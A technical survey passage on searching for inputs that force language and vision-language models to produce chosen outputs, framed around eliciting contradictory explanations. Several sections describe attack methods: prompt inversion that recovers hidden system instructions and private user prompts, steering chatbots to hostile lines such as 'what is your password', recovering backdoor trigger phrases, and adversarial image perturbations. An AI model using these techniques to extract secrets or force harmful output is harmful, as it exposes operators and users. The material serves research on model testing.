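Liu and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the similarity exceeded a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, around 80% to 100% of attempts succeeded, but this is a lenient standard, because even the original messages averaged between 0.44 and 0.57. Results were better for targets that the chatbot had produced in reply to other tweets. For those of four or more words, around 80% of attempts passed a threshold of 0.7. Liu and colleagues attributed the difference to the chatbot's tendency to give generic replies, which makes the specific sentences that people write hard to obtain.

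A reply can score high on similarity and still be far from an exact match. For the target "i'm just trying to be a good person", the chatbot replied, "i'm not. i'm just trying to be a better person", which scored 0.952. The measure would be as misleading as BLEU for contradictory explanations, since a model that repeated its original explanation would often receive almost the full reward.

A year later, in *Chat as Expected* (Liu, Derr and colleagues, 2020), members of the same team instead trained a new network for each target sentence, in up to 50 rounds. Their settings allow up to about 250 chatbot queries per round, or 12,500 per target, compared with 200 for the reusable generator. The average similarities for the three length groups were 0.690, 0.726 and 0.748. The gain over the reusable generator is clear for very short targets but only 0.02 to 0.03 for the others, which is small for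 so many extra queries.

### Who first aimed at complete sentences?

Camburu and colleagues, who posted their paper in October 2019, believed they were the first to aim at complete target sentences. He and Glass had already done so, as had Liu and colleagues in a paper posted a month earlier. Like Camburu and colleagues, Liu and colleagues trained a reverse model to reach their targets. They discuss He and Glass as the closest earlier work and mention an attack that altered images to make a captioning model output chosen sentences.

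The claim to be first is therefore wrong as stated, but the two reverse models appeared only a month apart, so Camburu and colleagues may well have developed theirs independently. Their search does differ from both earlier ones because it keeps the context fixed and derives each target from the model's own output. It is also stricter than Liu and colleagues' search, which accepts sentences similar to the target, though some of Liu and colleagues' results matched exactly. For example, the message "neither ready pls" made the chatbot give the target reply, "i'm not ready for this".

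### Rewarding the contradiction itself

A search for contradictions may not need a target sentence. Yu and Sagae (2021), in *Automatically Exposing Problems with Neural Dialog Models*, trained a system to provoke contradictions from the chatbot BlenderBot and used a classifier to recognise them. They argue that nobody can write the target responses in advance, because what contradicts a chatbot depends on the conversation so far. This is a good objection to a fixed list of targets, but Camburu and colleagues avoid the problem by writing their list only after the model has given its first explanation.

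Yu and Sagae's method uses BlenderBot to write messages to itself. They place a few trainable vectors in front of the conversation, which steer BlenderBot as it writes the next user message. They then remove the vectors and let BlenderBot reply as usual. The classifier scores how strongly the reply contradicts the conversation, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the vectors. The weights of BlenderBot never change. For a message $x$ and a reply $y$, the reward is

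$$R(x) = s(y) - \beta \log \frac{p(x \mid \text{conversation, vectors})}{p(x \mid \text{conversation})},$$

where $s(y)$ is the classifier's score. The second term lowers the reward for messages that BlenderBot would have been unlikely to write without the vectors, which keeps them natural.

In one conversation, BlenderBot wrote that country was its favourite music. The system's next message was "I like classic rock because it sounds better. I don't like country." BlenderBot then called country bland and boring. Human raters found contradictions in 28.14% of the replies to such messages, compared with 12.56% of the replies to messages BlenderBot wrote without the vectors.

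This improvement required training the vectors on the same conversations that Yu and Sagae used for the test. Vectors trained on other conversations raised the classifier's average contradiction score only from 18.24 to 19.55. There is thus little evidence that the method learned to provoke contradictions in general, whereas a reverse model learns to handle new targets.

The classifier's accuracy limits how good the reward can be, and the classifier was much less accurate on conversations between people and chatbots than on the human-written dialogues it was trained on. Its F1 score, which combines the share of contradictions it finds with the share of its warnings that are correct, was 59 on the chatbot conversations and 93 on the human-written dialogues. With longer training, the system also used more stock phrases such as "I don't understand you" and "You are not", which raised the reward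 but made the messages less coherent and less varied.

### Investigator agents

Current language models can serve as reverse models themselves. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B to write prompts that make another copy of Llama-3.1 8B produce a chosen text. They call the trained model an investigator. Write $y$ for the target text, $x$ for a prompt, $p_m$ for the model under test and $q$ for the investigator. Training aims to maximise

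$$\mathcal{L}(q) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_m(y \mid x)\big] + \beta_1\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(x \mid y)\big] - \beta_2\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_m(x)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over targets and over the prompts that the investigator writes for them. The first term rewards prompts that make the target likely. The second is the entropy of the investigator, which is high when it writes many different prompts for the same target. The third penalises prompts that the model under test finds improbable as text, which discourages gibberish. The weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set the importance of variety and fluency.

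With both weights equal to 1, the objective has a simple interpretation. For one target $y$, the quantity inside the average is

$$\log p_m(y \mid x) + \log p_m(x) - \log q(x \mid y).$$

The first two terms add up to the log-probability of $x$ and $y$ together, which is also $\log p_m(y) + \log p_m(x \mid y)$. The objective for this target is therefore

$$\log p_m(y) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(x \mid y)\,\|\,p_m(x \mid y)\big),$$

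where KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are the same. The investigator cannot change $\log p_m(y)$, so the best it can do is to make $q(x \mid y)$ equal to $p_m(x \mid y)$. In Bayesian terms this is the posterior, the probability of each prompt given that the target followed it. It depends both on how common the prompt is and on how reliably it leads to the target.

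Suppose the target is "over the lazy dog". The prompt "Repeat after me: over the lazy dog" might produce it with probability 0.9, and "The quick brown fox jumps" with probability 0.8. If only these probabilities counted, the investigator should always choose the first prompt. But if the second prompt is ten times as common in ordinary text, its posterior probability is about nine times that of the first.

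### From supervised training to Frank-Wolfe

Li and colleagues trained the investigator in three stages. The first was the usual reverse training, on a million pairs. For each pair, they took a 64-token passage from the web and had the model under test continue it by greedy decoding. The investigator learned to predict the passage from the continuation. After this stage, its prompts were on the right topic but often failed to make the target likely.

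The second stage used direct preference optimisation, or DPO, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. The investigator writes five prompts for a target, and the model under test assigns the target a probability after each one. In any pair of prompts, the one that gives the target the higher probability is the winner $x^w$ and the other is the loser $x^l$. Training then maximises

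$$\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{q(x^w \mid y)}{q_{\text{ref}}(x^w \mid y)} - \beta \log \frac{q(x^l \mid y)}{q_{\text{ref}}(x^l \mid y)}\right),$$

where $q_{\text{ref}}$ is the investigator before this round of training and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The expression grows when the winner becomes more probable relative to the loser. The weight $\beta$ controls how closely the investigator stays to its starting point.

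DPO worked, but it often led the investigator to rely on a single trick. Its prompts told the model to repeat the target, as in "repeat after me, most inexhaustible source of magic", or contained most of the target themselves. This trick would not help in a search for contradictory explanations, because a vision-language model might well comply with "Repeat after me: there is no dog in the image" without the sentence being its reason for an answer. RevExpl had little opportunity to learn the trick, because the hypotheses in its training data describe scenes.

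DPO cannot simply put more weight on variety, because its single parameter $\beta$ plays the part of both $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. Li and colleagues separated the two with a third stage based on Frank-Wolfe optimisation, a method from 1956. It replaces the difficult part of an objective with a linear approximation, solves the easier problem and mixes the solution into the previous ones. Here the difficult part includes the extra entropy, whose gradient contains the term $-\log q(x \mid y)$. Each round of the method therefore amounts to another run of DPO with the reward

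$$\log p_m(y \mid x) - \lambda \log \bar{q}(x \mid y), \qquad \lambda = \beta_1 - \beta_2,$$

where $\bar{q}$ is the average of the investigators from earlier rounds. A prompt that they would readily have written earns less. For example, let $\lambda$ be 0.5, the value in their experiment. If the earlier investigators give a repetition prompt a log-probability of −5, it earns a bonus of 2.5. A prompt that they would almost never write, with a log-probability of −60, earns 30.

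The first round has no earlier investigators to avoid, so it is ordinary DPO. Later rounds found other strategies. For the target "most inexhaustible source of magic", one prompt was "Famous quote from JK. Rowling: Words are our", a quote that the target completes. For a passage about red pandas, another prompt listed the animal's size and weight, as a fact sheet would.

Li and colleagues tested each investigator on 4,096 texts that the model under test had produced by greedy decoding. The scores below are log-probabilities of the target, so values closer to zero are better.

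| Investigator | Average score | Score of the best prompt per target | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| Round 1 (DPO) | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Round 2 | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
| Round 3 | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
| Round 4 | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| All four rounds combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

DPO has the best average score and the least variety. Round 2 does worse than supervised training alone because it cannot reuse the strategy that worked. The combined investigator ranks third on average score, but its best prompt for each target scores higher than any other investigator's. The best prompt matters more than the average one because a searcher needs only one working input per target.

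These scores don't measure how often greedy decoding would have produced the target exactly. The test was also favourable because the model had already produced every target, so each was certain to have a working prompt, whereas a contradictory explanation might not have one.

### Finding a response first, then a prompt

A searcher often wants a response with a particular meaning and would accept many wordings. Li and colleagues specify such a goal as a question about the response and the desired answer. A second language model, the verifier, takes the response and outputs the probability of that answer. In an early test, training the investigator directly on the verifier's score did no better than supervised training. Both scored −1.13 on a logarithmic scale where higher is better.

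Li and colleagues had more success with two stages. One investigator writes a response that satisfies the description, and another finds a prompt that produces this response, using the method for exact texts. This scored −0.70, slightly better than the −0.77 of the prompts that originally produced the test responses. The search of Camburu and colleagues follows the same order but uses hand-written rules instead of a trained model. Li and colleagues did not apply their method to explanations, but the verifier could be given the question "Does this contradict the earlier explanation?"

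They did apply it to false statements, using 3,600 pairs of a question and an incorrect answer from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that many people answer wrongly. For each pair, they sought a prompt that would make Llama-3.1 8B-Instruct support the incorrect answer. With 25 prompts per pair, the combined investigator succeeded for 85.2% of pairs, as judged by a language model. Pooling the prompts from three rounds, 75 per pair, raised this to 93%. Supervised training alone reached 81.7% with 25 prompts, so the later stages added only 3.5 percentage points.

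Two of the published examples differ in how much they reveal about the model. In one, the target was the false belief that the colour of red capes angers bulls. The investigator asked which visual and auditory cues matadors use, and the model replied that the cape's "movement and color" stimulate the bull to attack. Nothing in the question suggested the error. In the other, the target was the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The prompt was a first-person story by someone who had just been bitten, and the model continued the story. This counts as a success, but it is weak evidence that the model would give the same answer to a sincere question. An automatic judge that checks only whether the response supports a statement can miss this difference.

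### Any working input or the original one?

Reverse models can also be used to recover the original input, such as the hidden instructions that companies often give a language model or the private information that users type in. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) study whether someone who sees only the outputs can recover such text, a task they call language model inversion. A differently worded input that produces the same output would not count as a success in this task, though it would in a search for an explanation. Exact recovery is rare. An earlier method, output2prompt, which trains a reverse model on outputs, exactly recovered 3.99% of user prompts from eight datasets and none of the hidden system instructions.

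In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) first trained a right-to-left model using only text generated by the model under test, Qwen3-0.6B. They had Qwen continue from each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary for up to 256 tokens. They then reversed these passages and trained the new model to predict the next token of the reversed text, which is the previous token in normal reading order. Finally, they fine-tuned it on 400 real prompts with Qwen's responses. To recover a prompt, the model receives the response in reverse and generates the prompt backwards from its last token.

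On 100 test prompts, the recovered text scored 64.77 on a measure that Suhail and colleagues call exact match. The score probably gives partial credit for matching tokens, because the percentage of 100 prompts recovered in full would be a whole number. They also ran the recovered prompts through Qwen, and the new responses scored 61.79 on the same measure when compared with the original ones.

In the comparison with output2prompt, a good paraphrase of the original prompt was usually not enough to reproduce the response token by token. The best version of output2prompt produced prompts slightly closer in meaning to the originals, with a similarity of 89.4 against 86.1, but the responses to those prompts scored only 24.17 for exact match. These responses were often long. A one-sentence explanation should be easier to reproduce, but it is still worth trying several wordings of a promising input.

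A reverse model can supply those wordings if it samples its output. For one response about competitors' prices, Suhail and colleagues printed seven recovered prompts. One was the original, "How to reach out to competitors to find their pricing strategies?" Another was a question about what tactics a company could use to learn a competitor's pricing strategy. A searcher would run all seven and keep any that produced the target, even though six would count as errors if the goal were to recover the hidden prompt.

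## How can an input be found by direct optimisation?

A searcher who has the model's weights can optimise the input directly, without first training a reverse model. The searcher starts from arbitrary text, uses gradients to change it step by step so that the target output becomes more probable, and stops when the model produces that output. Each new target needs its own search.

Gradient search is difficult on text because text comes in whole tokens. A model represents each token in its vocabulary by a fixed list of numbers, called its embedding. A gradient step shifts those numbers slightly, and the result almost never matches the embedding of any token. Gradient search is easier on images because a pixel's brightness can change by small amounts.

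### Rounding to the nearest word

An obvious remedy is to let the numbers vary freely, then replace each list with a real word. He and Glass tried this on a dialogue model they had trained on Ubuntu technical support conversations. Their targets were 500 ordinary replies, such as "i have no idea what that is", which the model had already produced by greedy decoding, so a working input existed for every target.

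When they optimised the embeddings without any restriction, the model produced 95% of the targets. But the inputs were lists of numbers that no user could type. They then optimised one-hot vectors, which have one entry for each word in the vocabulary, with 1 for the chosen word and 0 for all the others. During the search each entry could take any value between 0 and 1, and a penalty pushed the vectors back towards the one-hot form:

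$$\sum_{t} \Big( \|x_t\|_1 - 2 \max_j x_{t,j} \Big).$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector at position $t$, and $\|x_t\|_1$ is the sum of its entries. The penalty is lowest when one entry is 1 and the rest are 0. This search reached 63.4% of the targets. When He and Glass then replaced each vector with the word corresponding to its largest entry, the model produced none of the targets.

The penalty had brought the vectors very close to one-hot before rounding, but the small rounding errors still added up along the sentence because the model processed its input one word at a time and updated an internal state at each step. One relaxed input had produced "i think i 'm really bad", but after rounding it produced "i have n't tried it yet".

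Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) met the same problem in *Seq2Sick* with a model that summarises news. They optimised embeddings freely, then took the nearest real word at each position, and failed on all 100 texts they tried. They explain that in a space with hundreds of dimensions, even the nearest word can be far from the optimised embedding.

### Changing one word at a time

He and Glass therefore designed a search, gibbs-enum, that only ever considers real words. Its loss combines the improbability of the target with the improbability of the input as ordinary text:

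$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(e_i \mid x, e_1, \dots, e_{i-1}) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k} \log p_{\text{LM}}(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The target $e$ has $n$ words and the input $x$ has $k$ words. The second sum comes from a separate language model, and $\lambda$ is 1 when the input has to be fluent and 0 otherwise. The search works as follows:

1. Start with random words, or with a sentence from the language model if fluency matters.
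2. At the first position, compute the gradient of the loss. This gives a rough estimate, for every word in the vocabulary at once, of how much that word would lower the loss.
3. Run the model with each of the 100 words that have the best estimates, and keep the word that gives the lowest loss.
4. Do the same at each of the other positions. One pass through the whole input is a sweep.
5. Stop after a sweep that brings no improvement, or after 50 sweeps.
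6. Repeat the search from ten random starts and keep the best input.

Suppose the input has ten words and the vocabulary has 10,000. There are $(10^4)^{10} = 10^{40}$ possible inputs. The search evaluates at most

$$100 \times 10 \times 50 \times 10 = 500{,}000$$

of them, or one in $2 \times 10^{34}$. It also computes up to 5,000 gradients. The gradient is a poor guide to the effect of a jump from one word to a completely different one, so the algorithm uses it only to draw up the shortlist and then checks each word by running the model.

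On a model with attention, which lets every input word influence each output word directly, Gibbs-enum found inputs for 82.8% of the ordinary replies, while rounding found none. On a simpler model, which passes on only its final internal state, Gibbs-enum found inputs for 65%. All the targets were reachable, so the remaining 17% and 35% were failures of the search. More restarts and longer shortlists helped at first, but on the simpler model the success rate soon levelled off at around 60%. One likely reason is that the search can miss two words that lower the loss only when used together.

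The search by He and Glass can change the whole input. A search for a contradictory explanation would sweep only the positions in the variable part, such as the hypothesis, and leave the premise unchanged.

### What counts as a hit

He and Glass used the ordinary replies to test the algorithm. Their real targets were 1,000 hostile sentences that a support assistant should never output. In a greedy hit, the model produces the exact target by greedy decoding. The other kinds of hit concern sampling and use the threshold mentioned earlier, the average log-probability of the words in real replies. An average hit requires the target's average log-probability to pass this threshold, and a minimum hit requires every word to pass it. Both also have a fluent version, in which the input must be about as probable as ordinary sentences.

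For one of the Ubuntu models the threshold was −3.95, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.019 per word. A target with one very improbable word can still be an average hit, but not a minimum hit. For example, if four words of a target have probability 0.2 and the fifth has 0.0001, their geometric mean is about 0.044. This is above 0.019, so the target counts as an average hit although the model would hardly ever output the fifth word.

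Even a minimum hit does not mean the target is likely to appear. "What is your password" has five tokens, including the end-of-sentence marker. If each token is exactly at the threshold, the whole sentence has a probability of about one in 380 million. Many real replies are just as improbable, because a person could have written so many other things. A searcher who needs the exact explanation should therefore look at the greedy hits.

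The table shows the share of hostile targets hit in the three models with attention. He and Glass trained these models on Ubuntu support conversations, recorded telephone calls (Switchboard) and film subtitles (OpenSubtitles).

| Kind of hit | Ubuntu | Switchboard | OpenSubtitles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 0% | 6.6% |
| Minimum | 16.7% | 0.1% | 29.4% |
| Average | 57.7% | 20.8% | 73.5% |
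| Minimum, fluent input | 10.2% | 0% | 9.8% |
| Average, fluent input | 49.2% | 19.6% | 60.8% |

Only the subtitle model had greedy hits, and its training data contained many hostile lines. Requiring fluent inputs had little effect on the number of average hits but removed two thirds of the subtitle model's minimum hits. The fluent inputs are odd but readable. For example, "what is the problem ? ? ? ? how to change the password" raised the probability of "what is your password" enough for a minimum hit. An input found without the fluency requirement ended in "go you go stop ready them" and made the subtitle model reply "that 's enough".

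The telephone model was the hardest to steer, probably because it used its input so little. A model with a perplexity of 50 is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words. Access to the previous sentence lowered perplexity from 61.7 to 51.0 on the Ubuntu data, but only from 42.0 to 40.7 on the telephone data. Explanations tend to reuse words from the input, so a model that explains its answers should be easier to steer than the telephone model.

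He and Glass also tried 500 random strings of common words as targets and got no hits of any kind. This is a problem for rule-generated lists of contradictory statements, because many of the statements are garbled. A direct search may use all 500,000 of its evaluations on a garbled target and find nothing, whereas a reverse model often reaches a better-formed target instead.

### Keywords and short phrases

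Some earlier searches did not require a complete sentence. In the attack on summarisers mentioned above, Cheng and colleagues required only that the summary contain certain keywords. To avoid the rounding problem, they replaced the vectors with real words after every gradient step, so that the next gradient was computed on real text. One penalty kept most of the original words unchanged, and another kept the vectors near the embeddings of real words.

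On 500 texts of about 36 words each, this worked for 99.6% of single keywords, 87.8% of pairs and 37.4% of triples. The search changed an average of 2.2 words for single keywords, 5.1 for pairs and 9.3 for triples. In a text about food shortages, the search for the keywords "police arrest" changed "north korea is entering its fourth winter" to "north detectives is apprehended its fourth winter". The summary then began, "north police arrest fourth winter".

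The steep fall does not show that longer targets are always so much harder, since the same method still succeeded for 69.6% of triples in English-to-German translation. The keywords were random words, so many triples would be hard to fit into any sensible summary, and the search had to stay close to the original text.

Jones and colleagues used a search called ARCA on two language models, GPT-2 with 762 million parameters and GPT-J with six billion. In one test, the target outputs were the names of the 100 US senators. The prompt could not share any token with the name, which ruled out instructions to repeat the name. On GPT-2, ARCA succeeded in 72% of attempts on average, compared with 58% for an older method, AutoPrompt. When the prompt could contain only lower-case tokens, ARCA succeeded in 55% and AutoPrompt in 30%. Some prompts revealed factual errors. For example, GPT-2 continued "Oklahoma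 Senator" with "John Cornyn", who represents Texas.

ARCA improves on the older method by making better shortlists. A gradient estimate becomes less reliable the further a candidate is from the word at which the gradient was computed. ARCA therefore puts several random words in the current word's place, computes a gradient for each and averages them, rather than using only the current word.

Longer targets were still difficult. For three-token offensive phrases, every method failed more often than it succeeded, though some of these phrases may have had no working prompt. Among the phrases that GPT-2 produced in at least one run of any method, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time and AutoPrompt 29%. Even a short explanation such as "Snowboarding is not done outside" has more than three tokens.

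### Searching for a property

ARCA can also search without a fixed target. The searcher writes a score $\phi(x, o)$ for the prompt $x$ and the output $o$, and the algorithm changes both to maximise

$$\phi(x, o) + \lambda \log p(o \mid x).$$

The first term rewards pairs with the desired property, and the second rewards outputs the model is likely to produce from the prompt. The search changes one token at a time, in the prompt $x$ or the output $o$, until the property holds and greedy decoding from $x$ produces $o$.

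When the search changes an output token, the gradient reflects how that token affects the probability of the tokens after it, but not how probable the token itself is. For the last token, the gradient of the second term is therefore zero. ARCA computes the token's own probability exactly, since one run of the model gives the probability of every possible token at that position, and uses the gradient only for the rest.

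Jones and colleagues used this method to find French prompts that GPT-2 continues in English. For example, GPT-2 continued "faire affluent lieu versdu" with "is of the poor". AutoPrompt, which lacks the exact calculation, never found such a pair.

In principle, the search could look for any output that contradicts an earlier explanation. This would remove the need for a list of targets, but a suitable score is hard to write. The language score adds up a value for each word, whereas contradiction depends on how words combine, and "a dog is an animal" differs from its negation by a single word. A neural classifier can judge whole sentences, but when Jones and colleagues used neural classifiers to score offensive language, the search found inoffensive outputs that the classifier wrongly scored as offensive. A classifier for contradictions could fail in the same way, and the search would then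 find the classifier's mistakes as well as the model's.

### Recovering the original input

Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, pursue a stricter goal, which is to recover the exact input behind an output. Their algorithm, SODA, goes back to relaxed one-hot vectors. At each position it keeps a list of unrestricted numbers $z_i$ and converts them into positive weights that add up to 1:

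$$\hat{h}_i = \operatorname{softmax}(z_i / \tau).$$

With a small temperature $\tau$, such as 0.05, nearly all the weight tends to fall on a single token. A gradient method called Adam adjusts the numbers, which also shrink slightly towards zero at every step. SODA regularly clears Adam's record of past gradients, and after a longer interval it restarts from new random numbers. At every step it also picks the highest-scoring token at each position and runs the model on this real text, so it detects a working input as soon as one appears.

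Given the model's probabilities for one output token, SODA recovered 79.5% of random inputs of one to ten tokens. This fell to 20.0% without the shrinking and to 44.2% without the regular resets. The best earlier method recovered 19.7%, and ARCA recovered 10.1%. He and Glass's failure with one-hot vectors was therefore specific to their procedure, since a relaxed search can find real text if it keeps checking and restarting.

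Length remains the main obstacle. On TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories, SODA recovered 98.5% of five-token inputs, 86.7% of seven-token inputs and 13.6% of ten-token inputs. On Qwen-2.5-3B, whose vocabulary is about three times as large, it recovered 42.4% of five-token inputs and none of nine or ten tokens. Natural sentences are easier to recover than random tokens. With 100 different starting points, SODA recovered some sentences of up to 17 tokens.

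All these results depend on having the model's output probabilities. When SODA had only 25 tokens of output text, its success rate on the random inputs dropped from 79.5% to 3.6%. A search for a chosen explanation also has only text to match, even with full access to the weights, because the searcher wrote the target and there are no recorded probabilities from an original run.

For text alone, SODA minimises

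$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \max_{v}\, p(v \mid x, e_1, \dots, e_{i-1}) - p(e_i \mid x, e_1, \dots, e_{i-1}) \Big).$$

Each term is the gap between the most probable token and the target token. The sum is zero exactly when greedy decoding produces the target, so this loss suits the search for an explanation better than the target's total probability does.

The 3.6% also understates what such a search can do, because it excludes other inputs that lead to the same text. In a test with inputs of up to three tokens, 48.8% of the inputs SODA found for ten-token outputs were not the original, but all of them would count as successes in a search for an explanation. SODA recovered the original input for 9.1% of these outputs, so it must have found a working input for about 18%. That is still low, since every output had at least one working input, though the search ran for only 1,000 steps. For 50-token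 outputs, every working input it found was the original.

### Do different inputs leave different traces?

Skapars and colleagues expected the probabilities to identify the input because of a theorem by Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. Write $r(s)$ for the model's internal state at the last token of a prompt $s$. This is the list of numbers from which the model computes the probabilities of the next token. The theorem covers the standard type of language model, a transformer that reads from left to right, and holds with probability 1 over the random weights with which training begins:

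$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s) \neq r(s').$$

The proof treats the squared distance between the states of two different prompts as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that random weights have no chance of landing on it. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing a single choice of weights that separates the prompts, for instance by having the model copy the first differing token into the final state. They then show that no finite number of ordinary gradient training steps moves the weights onto the thin set.

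They also compared billions of pairs of prompts on six models and found no pair that produced the same state. Two prompts would still share a state if they differed only in tokens with identical embeddings, and the proof does not cover models whose numbers have been rounded to save memory.

Their algorithm SipIt uses this result to recover prompts exactly, given the internal states at every position. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries tokens until one gives a matching state, then moves on to the second position. For a ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes at most 500,000 trials. Gibbs-enum has the same limit of 500,000 trials in the example above, but it isn't guaranteed to succeed because it cannot confirm one word before moving on to the next.

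The theorem does not imply that different inputs produce different text. Greedy decoding keeps only the most probable token from the state at each step, so two questions about an image can produce different internal states but the same explanation, word for word.

### A search without backpropagation

All the searches above compute gradients by backpropagation, which works backwards through the model from the output to the input. In *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026) avoid this for a special class of small models. One of these models learned from sequences of coin flips, each from a coin with its own bias. Given the first few flips, the ideal prediction is an average over all possible coins, with more weight on those that fit the flips so far. A prompt changes the prediction by shifting these weights. For example, a prompt of six heads multiplies the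 relative weight of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time by $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$, and that of a fair coin by only $0.5^6 \approx 0.016$.

Posterior Prefix Tuning first samples 5,000 long sequences from the model with no prompt. The share of heads in each sequence gives the bias of one coin that the model can imitate. For any target behaviour, the method then works out which coins would produce it and which prompt would shift the weight to them. This second stage doesn't run the model, so the same 5,000 samples can be reused for any number of targets.

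Baker and colleagues got mixed results when they compared the method with greedy coordinate gradient, which, much like gibbs-enum, uses gradients to shortlist single-token changes. In one task, the symbols stood for opening and closing brackets, and the model had to continue with four correctly balanced ones. On a second model, where each symbol depends on the one before, the better version of the new method found the best six-symbol prompt in every run. With 50-symbol prompts, the gradient search reached a 61% chance of a balanced continuation, while all versions of the new method stayed at about 2% or less.

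Generating the samples also takes a lot of computation. Each has 2,000 symbols, so the first stage takes ten million runs of the model. There are only 64 possible six-symbol prompts and 16 possible continuations, so computing the probability of every continuation after every prompt takes 1,024 runs, and the results can be reused for any target. The method therefore saves no work on prompts this short. It could save work only on longer prompts, such as those of 50 symbols, which are too numerous to list.

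This method is far from working for explanations in English. The experiments used two symbols and four-symbol continuations, and nobody can list the sources of English text the way one can list coins. The method also cannot yet keep part of the input fixed, which a search for contradictory explanations usually requires.

### Direct search or a reverse model?

The table compares the cost of several methods. The figure for ARCA comes from the tests by Skapars and colleagues.

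| Method | Access to the model | Work in advance | Work per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| RevExpl | Output text | Collect outputs and train a reverse model | One proposal and one run |
| Gibbs-enum | Weights | None for the search itself | Up to 500,000 runs for ten words |
| ARCA | Weights | None | Up to about 490,000 runs |
| SODA | Weights | None | Up to 100,000 gradient steps |
| Posterior Prefix Tuning | Generated samples | Ten million runs | No runs |

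A reverse model needs far less compute when there are many targets. For the 60 or so targets that the e-SNLI rules derive from "Dog is a type of animal", gibbs-enum could need 30 million runs with ten-word hypotheses, while a reverse model needs 60 proposals and 60 runs. SODA took about 12 seconds for 1,000 steps on TinyStories-33M. At that speed, it would take about nine years to get through the 24 million targets that Jang and colleagues tried in ten days. SODA also needs the length of the input in advance, so a searcher who does not know it has to repeat the search for each possible length.

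Direct searches also need the model's weights, which many companies keep private. One way round this is to search on an open model and try the result on a closed one. Jones and colleagues gave GPT-3 100 prompts that they had found with GPT-2, and it produced the same first token for half of them, though matching one token is much less than matching a full sentence. Reverse models can work from text alone, but a target explanation provides only a single sentence. That is enough for the right-to-left model of Suhail and colleagues, which needs only one response, but not for output2prompt, which uses about 64 responses to the same hidden prompt.

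Reverse models also tend to produce more readable inputs, because they learn from real inputs and mostly imitate them. Adding a fluency term to a direct search helps, but the search must then balance fluency against the target when choosing each word. Jones and colleagues added such a term and also fixed the first words of some prompts, for example to "Did you hear that". Even without these measures, their prompts for GPT-J were more natural than those for GPT-2, so direct searches may produce more readable inputs with better models.

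Imitating real inputs is a weakness when the input that works is unlike any of them. Skapars and colleagues tested SODA on a model that other researchers had trained to misbehave after certain secret phrases. SODA recovered six of the phrases in under 1,000 steps each, including "older filter then brands external", which a reverse model trained on ordinary text would be unlikely to propose. However, SODA had the output probabilities in this test, and a searcher who starts from an invented explanation would not have them.

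## What changes when the image can be altered?

The searches described so far change words and keep any image fixed. A search can also keep the question fixed and change the image. This makes the target much easier to reach because pixels, unlike words, can change by small amounts, so every gradient step produces another usable image. But the result is harder to interpret, because the explanations for the original and altered images may no longer describe the same scene.

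Let $x_c$ now be the question, which stays fixed, and $x_v$ the image. The usual objective is

$$\min_{\delta}\; -\log p(e \mid x_c,\, x_v + \delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the image and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single colour value. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of $\epsilon = 4/255$ therefore lets every value move by up to four levels, or 1.6% of the range, which people can hardly see.

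The searcher must still round the result to whole levels, but this does little harm because neighbouring levels are almost identical. There is also far more to adjust, with 150,528 values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels compared with only ten words in a ten-word hypothesis.

A search over images, unlike a search over questions, needs a limit on how far the new image may be from the original. Without this limit, the searcher could replace a photograph of a dog with one of an empty room, and the explanation "there is no dog in the image" would be correct.

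### Making a captioning model output a chosen sentence

In *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) present what they describe as the first adversarial examples for image captioning. Their method, Show-and-Fool, alters a photograph so that the model Show-and-Tell gives it a chosen caption. For example, the model captioned an altered photograph of a stop sign "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed."

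Show-and-Fool doesn't maximise the caption's probability directly. The model gives every word in its vocabulary a raw score at each position. Let $z_t^{(k)}$ be the score of word $k$ at position $t$, and $S_t$ the target word there. The loss is

$$\sum_t \max\Big\{-\kappa,\; \max_{k \neq S_t} z_t^{(k)} - z_t^{(S_t)}\Big\}.$$

Each term falls as the target word's score rises above that of the next-best word, and stops falling once the gap reaches $\kappa$. Making that word more certain then doesn't lower the loss, so the search works on the words that haven't reached that gap. SODA's loss for text also compares each target token with the highest-scoring one. Show-and-Fool sets no fixed limit on the size of the change, but adds its square to the loss and tries several weightings of the two.

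The model produced the exact target caption 95.8% of the time on 1,000 photographs. When the caption only had to contain certain keywords, the success rate was 97.1% for one keyword, 97.5% for two and 96.0% for three. The attack on text summarisers by Cheng and colleagues did far worse with three keywords.

Part of this difference comes from the choice of targets. Cheng and colleagues used random words. In Show-and-Fool, Chen and colleagues used only captions that the model had already produced for other photographs, and took their keywords from such captions, because a captioning model can only output the kinds of sentence it has learned. The closest comparison for text is He and Glass's test on replies that their dialogue models had already produced, and its success rates were still below 95.8%.

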